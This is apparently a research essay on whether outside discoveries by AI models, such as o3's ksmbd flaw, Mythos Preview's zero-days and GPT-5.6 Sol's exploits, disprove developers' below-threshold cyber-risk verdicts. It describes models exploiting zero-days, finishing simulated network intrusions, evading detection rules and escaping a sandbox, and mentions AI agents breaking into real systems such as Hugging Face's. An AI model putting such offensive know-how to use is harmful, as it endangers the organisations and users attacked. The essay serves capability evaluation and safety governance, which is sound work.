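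Epoch AI could not do the same for discovery, because every public benchmark of finding flaws in source code had become too easy. It looked instead at the number of serious vulnerabilities that 21 large organisations recorded, which was 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. This increase is weaker evidence of better models than it seems, because Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to finding flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones on that budget.

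Curl, a tool for transferring data, is one of the most heavily audited programs in the world, and its maintainers had already run several AI scanners over its code. Mythos Preview found one more low-severity vulnerability and reported four false positives. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that AI systems were already very good at discovery. It could also mean that curl had few flaws left to find.

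Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview is very capable at finding flaws but that earlier models were too, and that its clearest advantages are fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. Some later figures support the claim about false alarms. Anthropic ran the model on 281 open-source projects and collected 23,019 candidate flaws. Outside firms reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726, or about 91%, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human*. Heelan had estimated about one good report in 50 with o3.

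The two rates aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic filters its candidates before anyone outside sees them and sends the most severe ones for checking first. The other 21,119 may contain more false alarms. But a large drop in false alarms would matter for the verdicts even if the model found no new kinds of flaw, because checking took up so much of the expert's time in the o3 case.

Epoch AI also suggests that the false alarms fell partly because the model is so good at exploiting flaws. Exploiting a suspected flaw proves that it is real. If this is right, better exploitation makes discovery more useful, so the two are likely to become harder to separate as models improve.

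### From an exploit to a whole operation

The best public test of a whole operation is The Last Ones, a cyber range built by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). It simulates an attack on a company's network in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The agent has to explore the network, steal passwords, move from machine to machine, and take sensitive data from a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones.

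AISI gives the models very large token budgets because they keep making progress as they use more tokens. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in three of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports later results, including a newer version of Mythos Preview finishing it in six of ten attempts.

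| Model | Attempts and token limit | Finished |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 10, up to 100 million | 6 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 10, up to 100 million | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10, up to 100 million | 3 (AISI) or 1 (OpenAI) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10, up to 100 million | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10, up to 100 million | 0 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 up to 10 million, 5 up to 100 million | 0 |
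| Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex | each 15 up to 10 million, 5 up to 100 million | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4o | each 10, up to 10 million | 0 |

OpenAI reports in the GPT-5.5 system card that AISI's testing before release produced one success in ten attempts. AISI later reported three in ten. Neither OpenAI nor AISI explains the difference. AISI may have run the test again, perhaps on a later version, as it did with Mythos Preview. With only ten attempts, chance could also produce a gap of this size.

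The reason for the two figures is clearer for Mythos Preview. Epoch AI notes that some of the first evaluations used an early version, and that the version Anthropic's partners received in April was much stronger. A developer or institute that tests an early version can therefore underestimate the capability of the model people end up using, even if the testing is sound.

Opus 4.6's results show how far finding flaws can be from completing an operation. The model found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox, and Anthropic credits Claude with more than 500 zero-days in other open-source software. Yet Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps on an undefended network and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps in its first test.

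OpenAI's results are similar for the model family that did so well on QuickJS. OpenAI has 15 ranges of its own and counts one as passed if the model succeeds at least once in 16 tries. GPT-5.2-Codex passed 8, GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12, GPT-5.4 passed 11 and GPT-5.5 passed 14. GPT-5.2-Codex is not exactly the model Heelan used, but it seems a model could write sophisticated exploits and still fail nearly half of a set of simulated operations.

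Long operations are hard partly because the risk of failure compounds with each stage. Suppose a model has the same independent chance of passing each of the nine milestones in The Last Ones. It needs about an 87.5% chance at each milestone to finish 30% of the time (0.875⁹ ≈ 0.30), and about 94.5% to finish 60% of the time. So a model can be very good at every stage and still usually fail to finish, and a fairly small improvement at each stage can double its success rate. The real milestones differ in difficulty, but the calculation helps explain why models went so quickly from never finishing the range to finishing it more than half the time.

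A below-threshold verdict based on a model's failure to complete cyber ranges can go out of date quickly. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 was finding flaws in Firefox but could not finish the range The Last Ones. By April, a model from the same company could do both.

### What the range leaves out

The Last Ones is easier than an attack on a well-run company. AISI says the network has no active defenders and lacks the defensive tools that companies often install. The model also isn't penalized for actions that would set off alarms. Heelan thinks live networks are hard for AI agents because one wrong move can end the whole attempt, and the test leaves out that risk. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks, and says it can't tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

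The agent also starts with access to the network, so the range doesn't test how well it breaks in. OpenAI describes the weaknesses inside as common ones, such as unpatched software, bad settings and reused passwords. A model doesn't need to find zero-days to finish the range, and finding many doesn't guarantee that it will.

AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview failed because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. The newer version completed the range in three of ten attempts.

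In one of OpenAI's ranges, the agent has to learn the network's detection rules and avoid triggering them, and the system temporarily locks it out if it triggers too many at once. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 failed this range in all 16 tries, and GPT-5.5 passed it at least once. But a temporary lockout is a much weaker defence than a security team that removes the attacker for good. On Irregular's separate exercises in avoiding detection, GPT-5.5 succeeded 54% of the time, compared with 92% for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

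Anterola and colleagues call The Last Ones the best available public proxy for the abilities the thresholds describe, but they don't treat it as a direct estimate of how often real attacks would succeed. That seems right, because a model that finishes it may still be unable to automate operations against hardened targets.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the verdict below Critical

The dispute over o3 was about whether finding a zero-day contradicted a rating below High. The same question is harder for GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI rated it below Critical even though it had both found and exploited zero-days.

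According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the products in the FrontierCyber tests kept their normal defences, and nobody told the model where to look or how to attack. Each of Sol's 19 successes was therefore a real compromise of a commonly used product. The database flaw let a read-only user run commands on the server, and Irregular estimates that an experienced person would need several days to find and exploit it.

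In another case, Irregular asked the model to break out of a restricted environment for running code. The model searched the software's public change history and found a fix added 55 minutes before the test began. It inferred that the installed version probably still had the flaw, and it had a working exploit just five hours after the fix appeared. Users could not get the corrected version for another four days. The flaw was no longer strictly a zero-day, since the developers knew about it, but users were just as exposed.

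In Irregular's CyScenarioBench, which tests whole operations, Sol solved 7 of 11 long scenarios at least once, but its average success rate over all attempts was 28%. GPT-5.5 had also solved 7 and averaged 26%, while GPT-5.4 had solved 5 and averaged 9%. Epoch AI lists 29.2% for Mythos Preview on the same benchmark and zero for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

These results would be strong evidence against a verdict that Sol was below High, since Sol automated both discovery and exploitation on important systems. Irregular, an outside tester, had earlier assessed GPT-5.5, and OpenAI's summary of its view of what that model might do matches the vulnerability route to High almost word for word. OpenAI rated both models High, so it and Irregular agreed on this point.

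The results are weaker evidence that Sol was Critical. Irregular found that the model had clear limits in attacking hardened targets, coordinating an attack, and keeping it hidden. The model also did worse when a task required it to stay consistent over a long time or make quick decisions. Irregular calls it unreliable at carrying out many kinds of operation from start to finish. Some of the compromised phones had the latest security updates, so a critic can fairly say they were not easy targets, but they were part of a set of challenges in which the model failed about nine times in ten.

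Irregular adds that GPT-5.5 had also identified the most severe of these vulnerabilities. The finds therefore don't show that Sol reached a capability threshold its predecessor had not. If they prove the verdict on Sol wrong, the verdict on GPT-5.5, which OpenAI also placed below Critical, is probably wrong too. In OpenAI's own test on hardened software, GPT-5.5, much like Sol, found promising flaws and built partial exploits but no complete exploit chain. Opus 4.6 showed the same gap between finding and exploiting flaws in Firefox.

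Irregular tested the model without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public version, so the results show what the model can do, not what an ordinary customer could get from it. That is the right test for a capability threshold, but an outsider who repeated the finds through the public service would also have shown that the safeguards failed.

### Agents in real networks

In 2026, AI companies' own agents also broke into real organisations' systems, including Hugging Face's, and an intrusion is much closer to an end-to-end operation than a bug report is. How far these incidents count against a verdict depends on which model was involved and how its developer had rated it. In its August post on Astra, OpenAI said that Astra had no part in exploiting Hugging Face, but did not name the models that did. It also said that it had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High rather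 than Critical. If the agents ran on one of those models, the break-in is evidence about whether that model had reached Critical, and doesn't contradict any verdict that a model was below High.

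## How much a single find can prove

An outsider's find might show that a below-threshold verdict is false, or only that the developer's tests were a poor reason to believe a verdict that could still be true. Heelan's find with o3 supports the weaker claim much better than the stronger one.

### Rebutting and undercutting evidence

Developers reach their verdicts by defeasible inference, meaning that the premises support the conclusion but new information could take that support away. OpenAI, for example, reasoned roughly that o3 had done too poorly on hard cyber tests to have High capability.

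The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds of information that can defeat such an inference, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the premises support the conclusion in this case.

Pollock gives the example of an object that looks red, which is normally a good reason to believe that it is red. If you learn that red lights are shining on it, you lose that reason, because red light can make objects of other colours look red too. But you haven't learned that the object is some other colour, since red objects also look red in red light. To rebut the belief, you would need further evidence, such as seeing that the object is white when you carry it outside.

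Heelan's find mostly weakens the evidence for OpenAI's verdict. If o3 reports a flaw like the new one in about 1 run in 100, an ability that rare would show up only about 11% of the time in the 12 attempts that OpenAI allowed on each puzzle. OpenAI would probably have seen much the same results whether or not o3 could occasionally find real flaws, so the results were a poor reason to think it couldn't. But the find doesn't show that the verdict is wrong, because o3 could still be unable to exploit such a flaw unaided.

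OpenAI could fairly reply that its verdict never depended on o3 being bad at finding flaws. Evidence that o3 couldn't exploit flaws would be enough to rule out the vulnerability route to High, and o3's failures on the cyber ranges count against the other route. But OpenAI tested exploitation largely with the same kinds of puzzles and the same limit on attempts, so a find that casts doubt on those methods also weakens the evidence about exploitation, though less directly.

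If a find undercuts a developer's evidence for a verdict, the developer can still support the verdict with new evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, for Pollock, a conclusion is warranted if at least one argument for it ultimately survives the objections. OpenAI could have asked o3 hundreds of times to find and exploit flaws in real software. If the model had failed every time, the below-threshold verdict would have had better support than it had before Heelan's find.

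### What a find would need to show

A find directly rebuts a verdict only if it shows the model doing what the threshold describes, under conditions the verdict covers. The table splits this into seven requirements and applies them to Heelan's find and OpenAI's High threshold.

| Condition | Why it matters | Heelan's find with o3 | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model version | developers sometimes test an earlier version than the one they sell | o3 as sold, about a month after release | probably |
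| Comparable access | a verdict doesn't cover a model that someone has since retrained for hacking | less access than OpenAI's testers had | yes |
| The act that the threshold names | High requires finding and exploiting flaws | found a flaw, no exploit | no |
| Required autonomy | High requires automation | an expert chose the code and checked the reports | no |
| Required class of target | the flaws must be "operationally relevant" | a file-sharing component of the Linux kernel | doubtful |
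| Enough reliability | rare successes are hard to use if someone has to check every report | about 1 run in 100 | doubtful |
| Gain over existing tools | a model adds little danger if attackers can already do the same | fuzzing had found similar flaws, but apparently not this one | partly |

The version of o3 that was tested is probably the one that made the find, because OpenAI gave its outside testers both early versions and the final release candidates. Matching the versions would be more of a problem for Mythos Preview, because its early version was weaker.

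The target is harder to judge. The Linux kernel runs on an enormous number of machines, but ksmbd, the component with the flaw, is off by default, according to the security firm Doyensec's *ksmbd vulnerability research* (2025). The kernel developer Eric Biggers recommended not using ksmbd at all, and in *Details on this supposed Linux Kernel ksmbd RCE* (2022) he called such bugs "totally predictable" in a complex, new network file server. The flaw that o3 found also depends on two connections sharing one login. Multi-channel support is off by default too, according to Doyensec's second post, *ksmbd* (2025), so an attacker may need a server with both ksmbd and multi-channel support turned on. A critic can still answer that a flaw reachable over the network matters to anyone who wants to attack the servers that do run ksmbd this way.

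Whether a find must show a gain over existing tools depends on the threshold. Google DeepMind defines its threshold by comparing the harm with what attackers could do without generative AI. Anterola and colleagues point out that OpenAI's thresholds specify no such comparison. But OpenAI's High threshold requires a model to remove an "existing" bottleneck, and a model can hardly do that if older tools have already removed it.

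People were finding flaws like o3's in ksmbd well before o3 did. Doyensec's researchers fuzzed ksmbd with syzkaller, an older tool that feeds the kernel large amounts of test input, and reported 23 bugs. Most were either use-after-free flaws, like the one o3 found, or reads or writes outside the memory the program should be using. The vulnerability database GCVE also lists a flaw from July 2023 that involves the timing of the same logoff command.

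But Doyensec's fuzzing took much more preparation than Heelan's prompts. The researchers wrote out the rules of the file-sharing protocol by hand and patched the login checks and a limit on requests. They ran the fuzzer on 20 virtual machines for several weeks, until it stopped reaching new code, then sorted the crashes manually. Their tests covered about 70% of the file containing the flaw o3 found, but they didn't list that flaw. o3 therefore seems to have added something, at least by saving effort.

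It is less clear how much o3 improved on earlier language models. If o3 and Sonnet 3.7 were equally good at spotting the known flaw, a gap at least as large as the one Heelan measured (8 successful runs against 3) would appear by chance about one time in five.

Even if critics won the arguments about the target, the reliability and the gain, the find alone would not rebut OpenAI's verdict, because it does not meet the conditions on the act and on autonomy.

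### What repeated runs can show

Heelan's figures also show why the number of attempts matters so much. With only the login code to read, o3 found the known flaw in 8% of runs, compared with 1% when it had the code for every request. The table gives the chance of at least one success in *n* independent runs, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, at each rate.

| Success rate per run | 10 runs | 30 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
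| 8% | 57% | 92% | more than 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |

If a model can do a task in 8% of runs, a tester who stops after ten runs would miss that ability almost half the time. If the rate is 1%, the tester would miss it nine times in ten. An outsider who runs the model 100 times would usually find both abilities. The two could then publish opposite conclusions about the same model without either having made a mistake.

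A developer usually has the reverse problem, because it has seen the model fail and needs to know how high the true success rate could still be. The exact 95% interval, a standard statistical method, gives the range of success rates reasonably compatible with a result. After *n* failures and no successes, the top of that range is 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*), the success rate at which *n* failures in a row would have a 2.5% chance.

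| Result | Compatible success rates |
|---|---|
| 0 successes in 10 runs | 0 to 31% |
| 0 in 12 | 0 to 26% |
| 0 in 30 | 0 to 12% |
| 0 in 100 | 0 to 4% |
| 2 in 10 | 3 to 56% |

Ten failures are therefore compatible with a model that succeeds almost one time in three. A developer would need 368 failures in a row to bring the upper bound down to 1%. o3's 30 unaided failures on OpenAI's online-retailer range rule out a reliable attacker, but not a success rate of up to 12%, which might be enough for a criminal who can target many shops.

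A few attempts at one task can't support a strong negative verdict by themselves, but a developer can reasonably combine results across tasks. Ten failures on each of forty varied tasks are much better evidence of weakness than ten failures on a single task. How low the success rate must be for a negative verdict also depends on whether a failed attempt could alert the defenders.

The formula can also overstate the chance of success, because it assumes that every run has the same chance. Suppose a model finds one of ten flaws in 80% of runs and never finds the other nine. Its average success rate is 8%, from which the formula predicts a 57% chance of finding a randomly chosen flaw at least once in ten runs. The actual chance is about 10%, because extra runs don't help with the nine flaws the model can't find. Heelan's 100 runs on one known flaw are therefore weak evidence of how often o3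 would find a different one.

### Which finds become public

Many people try a new model on code they know, and the ones who find something are more likely to write about it. Suppose 300 researchers each have an independent 1% chance of getting a real zero-day out of a model. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The public would then very likely hear of a find, even though nearly all the researchers got nothing.

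Selection also affects the figures from a single project. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview on OpenBSD about a thousand times, at a total cost of under $20,000. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but they warn that this number makes sense only in hindsight, since nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Anyone who quotes the $50 as the price of finding such a flaw leaves out the other runs. (To be fair to the model, those runs also produced several dozen more findings.)

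A flaw is just as real if 299 other people found nothing. But the fact that somebody published a find tells us less about the model, and Bayes' rule shows how much less. All the probabilities in this example are invented. A reader starts with a 10% chance that the model is above the threshold. She thinks that somebody would certainly report a find if it were above, and would do so with probability 0.95 if it were below. After a find, her estimate should be

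0.10 × 1 ÷ (0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 0.105

or about 10.5%, hardly more than before. Ten such finds, even if they were independent of each other, would raise it only to about 16%.

Now suppose a tester announces in advance which model and target she will use and how many attempts she will make, and commits to publishing the result either way. The model then exploits a hardened target without help. The reader gives this a probability of 0.6 if the model is above the threshold and 0.05 if it is below, so her estimate becomes

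0.10 × 0.6 ÷ (0.10 × 0.6 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 0.57

or 57%. If the model had failed the announced test, her estimate would have dropped to about 4.5%. The exploit is so much stronger as evidence because it is twelve times as likely from a model above the threshold as from one below it. For the find, the ratio is only 1.05.

A critic could reasonably say that 0.95 is far too high for May 2025, when Heelan's find came as a surprise. If the probability of a find from a model below the threshold were 0.3, the same find would raise the estimate from 10% to 27%. The verdict would still be more likely true than false, but OpenAI would have good reason to test the model again. The same argument is harder to make about a find in 2026, after outsiders had reported finding zero-days with several models below High.

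### Finds that weaker models can repeat

Some evidence exists on how easily models below a threshold can make a given find. If clearly weaker models can make the same find, it is only weak evidence that the model in question is strong.

The best-known test came from AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. Shortly after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, gave eight smaller or cheaper models the relevant code for two of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that all eight spotted the first, a 17-year-old bug in FreeBSD's file server that Mythos Preview had found and exploited on its own. Only one, GPT-OSS-120b, fully explained the second, a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. OpenAI had released the GPT-OSS models openly after finding that, even with extra training on hacking puzzles, they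 fell short of o3, which was below OpenAI's High threshold for cyber capability.

So merely finding the FreeBSD bug hardly separates strong models from weak ones. Finding the OpenBSD bug separates them better, though a model weaker than o3 could still explain that bug with enough help. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier cites AISLE's work when he questions how much of an advance the newest models are.

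Fort helped the models considerably by giving them the function that contained the flaw and some explanation of what the function did. For OpenBSD, Fort also told them to consider what happens when the sequence numbers wrap around, which is central to the flaw. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compares the task to telling a needle from a single straw. A penetration tester quotes the OpenBSD prompt in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* and concludes that AISLE's experiment shouldn't change anyone's estimate of Mythos Preview.

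Fort's follow-up shows another weakness. After a reader pointed out that one of the small models still reported a flaw in the corrected FreeBSD code, he ran six models three times on each version. They flagged the flawed version 18 times out of 18 and the corrected one 12 times out of 18, so a warning from these models was only 1.5 times as likely when the flaw was there. If one function in a hundred had a flaw, a warning would raise the chance that a given function was flawed from 1% to about 1.5%.

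The code-scanning company Semgrep then tested models without the hints (*Needles and haystacks*, 2026). It gave five models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the whole file for each flaw, eight times each. No model gave a fully correct account of either flaw, and most runs pointed to the wrong function. The models did much better when given only the function containing the flaw. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all recognised the FreeBSD problem in all eight runs. Semgrep marked strictly, and even these runs did not earn its top score, but the drop in performance on whole files is too large for strict marking to explain.

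The objection that the right code makes the task easier is therefore correct, but a person doesn't have to pick out that code. Vidoc Security, another company that sells AI security tools, had GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 divide each file into chunks, then sent a separate agent to examine each chunk. *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, the company's report, says that both models found the FreeBSD flaw in all three runs. Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 never did. On two other flaws, in FFmpeg and the encryption library wolfSSL, both models got close without identifying the actual problem.

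Opus 4.6 scored 3 out of 3 on the OpenBSD flaw with Vidoc and 0 out of 8 on the whole file with Semgrep. If its true success rate were the same in both experiments, a split this extreme would occur only 1 time in 165, so the difference probably comes from the set-up or the marking. A developer that tested the model only with Semgrep's method might conclude that it couldn't find such a flaw, and an outsider using Vidoc's workflow would then appear to prove the developer wrong.

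Vidoc's researchers still chose the files. AISLE answered this part of the objection with a simple scanner that sends every file in a project through a cheap model, then has the model review its own reports several times. In *System Over Model*, Fort tested the scanner with six models on the file with the FreeBSD flaw. They found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and reported it in the corrected version in only 1 of 18. A report was therefore 13 times as likely when the flaw was present, compared with 1.5 times in the earlier test. The samples are small and the two tests used different sets of models, but much of the improvement probably came from the reviewing.

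The scanner then used GPT-5.4-nano, the smallest model in OpenAI's range, to search about 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel. It produced hundreds of candidate bugs. The researchers reviewed the top 30 or 40 with coding assistants and reported several as new bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed at least one. All of this, including a scan of OpenBSD and tests of six models, cost under $100.

Fort doesn't claim that the scanner found the OpenBSD flaw again. He also tried it on 15 flaws that his company had found in the encryption library OpenSSL, and says it reliably detected only a handful. He presents results for one, chosen because the scanner detected it most reliably. He says so, but a reader who saw only the results table would overestimate the scanner.

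Comparing models by their number of finds has a similar problem. Mythos Preview found one vulnerability in curl. In the comments under *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, Fort says that AISLE's system then found six more that Mythos Preview had missed. That doesn't show that the models inside AISLE's system are stronger than Mythos Preview, since the company had been working on curl for months and had built its system for this purpose.

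Semgrep's *Mythos* makes a good point against dismissing the discovery of an old flaw because people could have found it: "But humans didn't." The same reply applies to the claim that small models could have found it. Recognising a flaw that someone else has just announced is easier than being the first to notice it, even if the model has never read the announcement, because the experimenter knows which file to test and which answer to look for.

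Exploits distinguish the models much better, as the Firefox results for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview showed. AISLE asked its small models only to describe how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw. The attack Anthropic described needed more than 1,000 bytes of code, but the flaw gave an attacker room for only about 300. Mythos Preview had got around this limit by spreading the attack over 15 requests. None of the small models proposed this. Several suggested other methods, but Fort didn't test them.

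Broad sets of tasks also distinguish between models better than a single find does. AISI found that the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on AISI's own cyber tasks as Opus 4.5, which had come out five months earlier.

The objection that a model was shown the right code is weaker when the original find involved the same kind of help. Mythos Preview began with whole projects, so a small model that reads one function hasn't matched it. But Heelan chose the code o3 read and told it which type of flaw to look for. A fair comparison would give weaker models the same 12,000 lines and the same prompt, 100 times each. None of these reproductions included that test, so they don't show how unusual o3's find was for a model below High.

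## Whether the thresholds were written to be hard to disprove

A critic who can't show that a particular find refutes a particular verdict can still argue that the companies wrote their thresholds so that no outsider could prove any verdict wrong. This argument makes two claims: that the thresholds make verdicts hard to disprove, and that the companies intended this. Anyone can check much of the first claim in published documents, because it depends on how the thresholds are worded and how the companies apply them. Vague wording is poor evidence for the second, because people also write vaguely when they are unsure or can't agree.

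The first claim is easy to exaggerate. In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol found and exploited zero-days in common products without being told where to look. If OpenAI had placed Sol below High, those results would have overturned the verdict on almost any reading of the threshold. Weaker results, including nearly everything outsiders found in 2025, are harder to judge because the published wording is unclear about whether they count.

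### Undefined terms and private tests

OpenAI doesn't define "reasonably hardened" or "operationally relevant", and Google DeepMind's 2025 threshold depends on "sufficient uplift". Suppose Heelan had followed his ksmbd find with a working exploit that o3 wrote unaided. OpenAI could have replied that a component switched off on most machines isn't operationally relevant, and neither side could have shown from the text whether that was right.

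In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI found the same weakness across the industry. They scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%.

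Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will accept. Their thresholds often use words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the commitments are so vague that it is hard to tell whether a company has kept them.

The scores measure what the companies put in writing, and the researchers acknowledge that practice may differ and that scoring involves judgement. A company can score well without a testable cyber threshold, as Anthropic did when it came first.

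Anterola and colleagues add that companies often rely on proprietary tests, so a third party can't verify whether a model has crossed a threshold. They reviewed the tests that might serve as a common standard, checking whether each had become too easy for models, whether others had replicated it, and whether it tracked real danger. They excluded VulnLMP, the main test behind GPT-5.6 Sol's rating below Critical, because too little about it is public. OpenAI described the set-up in the system card, but outsiders can't run the test to see whether a better prompt would change the result.

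OpenAI's indicative thresholds are also private. OpenAI sets them before testing, which is good practice, but nobody outside the company can hold it to them. Stein-Perlman's complaint was that the companies don't say what result would have changed their minds. The thresholds don't bind OpenAI either, because the final decision is a holistic judgement.

OpenAI promised more outside checking in 2023 than in 2025. The 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* committed the company to having independent third parties audit its evaluations, by reproducing the findings or reviewing the methods. The 2025 version commits it to working with outside evaluators if OpenAI decides that a release warrants deeper testing and such testing is available and feasible. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the new promise is weaker but more honest, because OpenAI had ignored the old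 one.

Google DeepMind can also change its alert thresholds after a model reaches them. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes these thresholds as a way to detect when a model may be nearing a dangerous capability level. If a model sets off an alert but staff judge that it is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, their response may include updating the threshold.

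That is reasonable for a threshold meant to give early warning. But an outsider who sees neither the old threshold nor the new one can't tell whether the company made a sensible correction or moved the threshold because its model crossed it. Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

### How the wording changed

If the companies had been making their thresholds steadily harder to test, each revision should be vaguer than the last. Google DeepMind's revisions roughly fit that pattern, while OpenAI's record is mixed.

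In December 2023, OpenAI defined two ways a model could reach its High threshold. A model with tools could find high-value exploits against hardened targets and build proofs of concept for them without human intervention, or it could carry out a whole operation involving such tasks after someone gave it a detailed strategy. OpenAI gave the example of an exploit that takes over an iPhone without the owner tapping anything, so people could probably have settled fairly quickly whether a model had done something comparable.

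The April 2025 version has no such example in its High definition, and it added the idea of removing bottlenecks to scaling. This part of the threshold became harder to test, because a direct test requires knowing what limits the number of attacks in the world and whether the model has removed that limit.

The High threshold also became easier to reach. A model that automates attacks through ordinary, publicly known flaws could now count as High, whereas the 2023 text required scarce exploits against hardened targets. A company that mainly wanted to avoid High ratings would have done better to keep the old wording.

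The revision of Critical, by contrast, made the threshold easier to test. The 2023 text required working zero-day exploits "across all software projects". Read literally, that wording could have kept a model below Critical because of a single program it failed to exploit, and no experiment could have covered all software. The 2025 text requires them in "many hardened real-world critical systems", which is still imprecise, but a tester could show that a model meets it.

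OpenAI also dropped its lower levels, explaining that they had played no operational part in its work. The old Medium level contained the only number in OpenAI's definitions of the cyber levels. A model reached Medium if it made attackers more productive on key tasks, with "more than twice the time saved" as the example. Researchers could have tested that by timing volunteers. But a Medium rating wouldn't have delayed a release, because OpenAI allowed itself to deploy models at that level.

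Some readers found even the 2023 text vague. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger Zvi welcomed it but thought the Critical thresholds were too high. He also warned that it relied on the company honouring its spirit and not gaming the metrics.

The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, set two fairly concrete cyber levels. A model reached the autonomy level if it could fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with limited security, and the enablement level if it could enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks, such as disrupting critical national infrastructure. A cyber range can test something close to the autonomy level. When Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks. Under the 2024 wording, a critic could have used that finding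 alone to make a strong case that the model had reached the autonomy level.

The company has revised the document three times since, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. By version 3.0, in September 2025, one threshold had replaced both levels. A model now reaches it if it gives enough uplift in high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". The new threshold omits the amateur and the weakly defended organisation, so a tester no longer knows whom to recruit or what to attack.

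The new threshold improves on the old one in one respect, because it specifies a comparison with a world without generative AI. But a critic would still need an estimate of worldwide harm to use it.

| Threshold | Earlier text | Later text | Effect on testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | unaided proofs of concept for high-value exploits, or unaided operations from a detailed strategy | removes bottlenecks to scaling, including by automating operations or the discovery and exploitation of relevant flaws | harder, though easier for a model to reach |
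| OpenAI, Medium | attackers much more productive, e.g. over twice the time saved | dropped | number lost |
| OpenAI, Critical (zero-day route) | zero-day exploits across all software | zero-day exploits in many hardened critical systems | easier |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | automated attacks on weakly defended organisations; amateurs enabled to make severe attacks | sufficient uplift for additional expected harm at severe scale | harder, apart from a stated comparison |

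OpenAI's December 2025 post on cyber resilience describes High in a way that matches neither version. Its first alternative, a working remote zero-day exploit against a well-defended system, looks stricter than the framework's vulnerability route, which doesn't require a new flaw, a remote attack or a well-defended target. Only the framework's other route requires well-defended targets. The first alternative reads more like OpenAI's 2023 definition of High, and it is easier to test because an exploit either works or doesn't. The second alternative, to "meaningfully assist" with stealthy intrusions, is looser and at least as vague as anything in the framework.

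Because there are two descriptions, a critic can cite the one that a find satisfies, and the company can cite the one that it doesn't. A model that assists an attacker might meet the December description without meeting the framework's requirement of automation. One that reliably exploits known flaws might meet the framework's requirement but not the December description.

### The case for broad thresholds

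Defenders can argue that a threshold tied to severe harm has to be broad, because nobody can list in advance every way a model might help cause a disaster. If OpenAI had listed only a few specific feats, it would have had no basis for acting on a dangerous model that did something else. The word "including" in the High threshold, which critics see as a loophole, also lets OpenAI rate a model High for an ability nobody had thought of.

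Narrow tests also go out of date quickly. OpenAI reports that scores on its capture-the-flag tests rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. Anterola and colleagues excluded Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag puzzles, because models already solve about 93% of it. They also left out OpenAI's in-house version of CyberGym, on which GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%.

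If a company had written "solves half of our puzzles" into its framework as a threshold in the summer of 2025, the threshold would have been testable, but a model would have crossed it within months, whether or not that model could attack a defended network. An outsider could easily have disproved a below-threshold verdict without learning much about how dangerous the model was.

This is a good argument for keeping the threshold broad, but not for hiding the pass marks. A company could keep a broad threshold, publish the tests and pass marks it currently uses to apply it, and openly replace them when models outgrow them. OpenAI reserves the right to redact disclosures to protect intellectual property or safety, but it is hard to see what an attacker or competitor would gain from knowing that a pass mark was, say, 80%.

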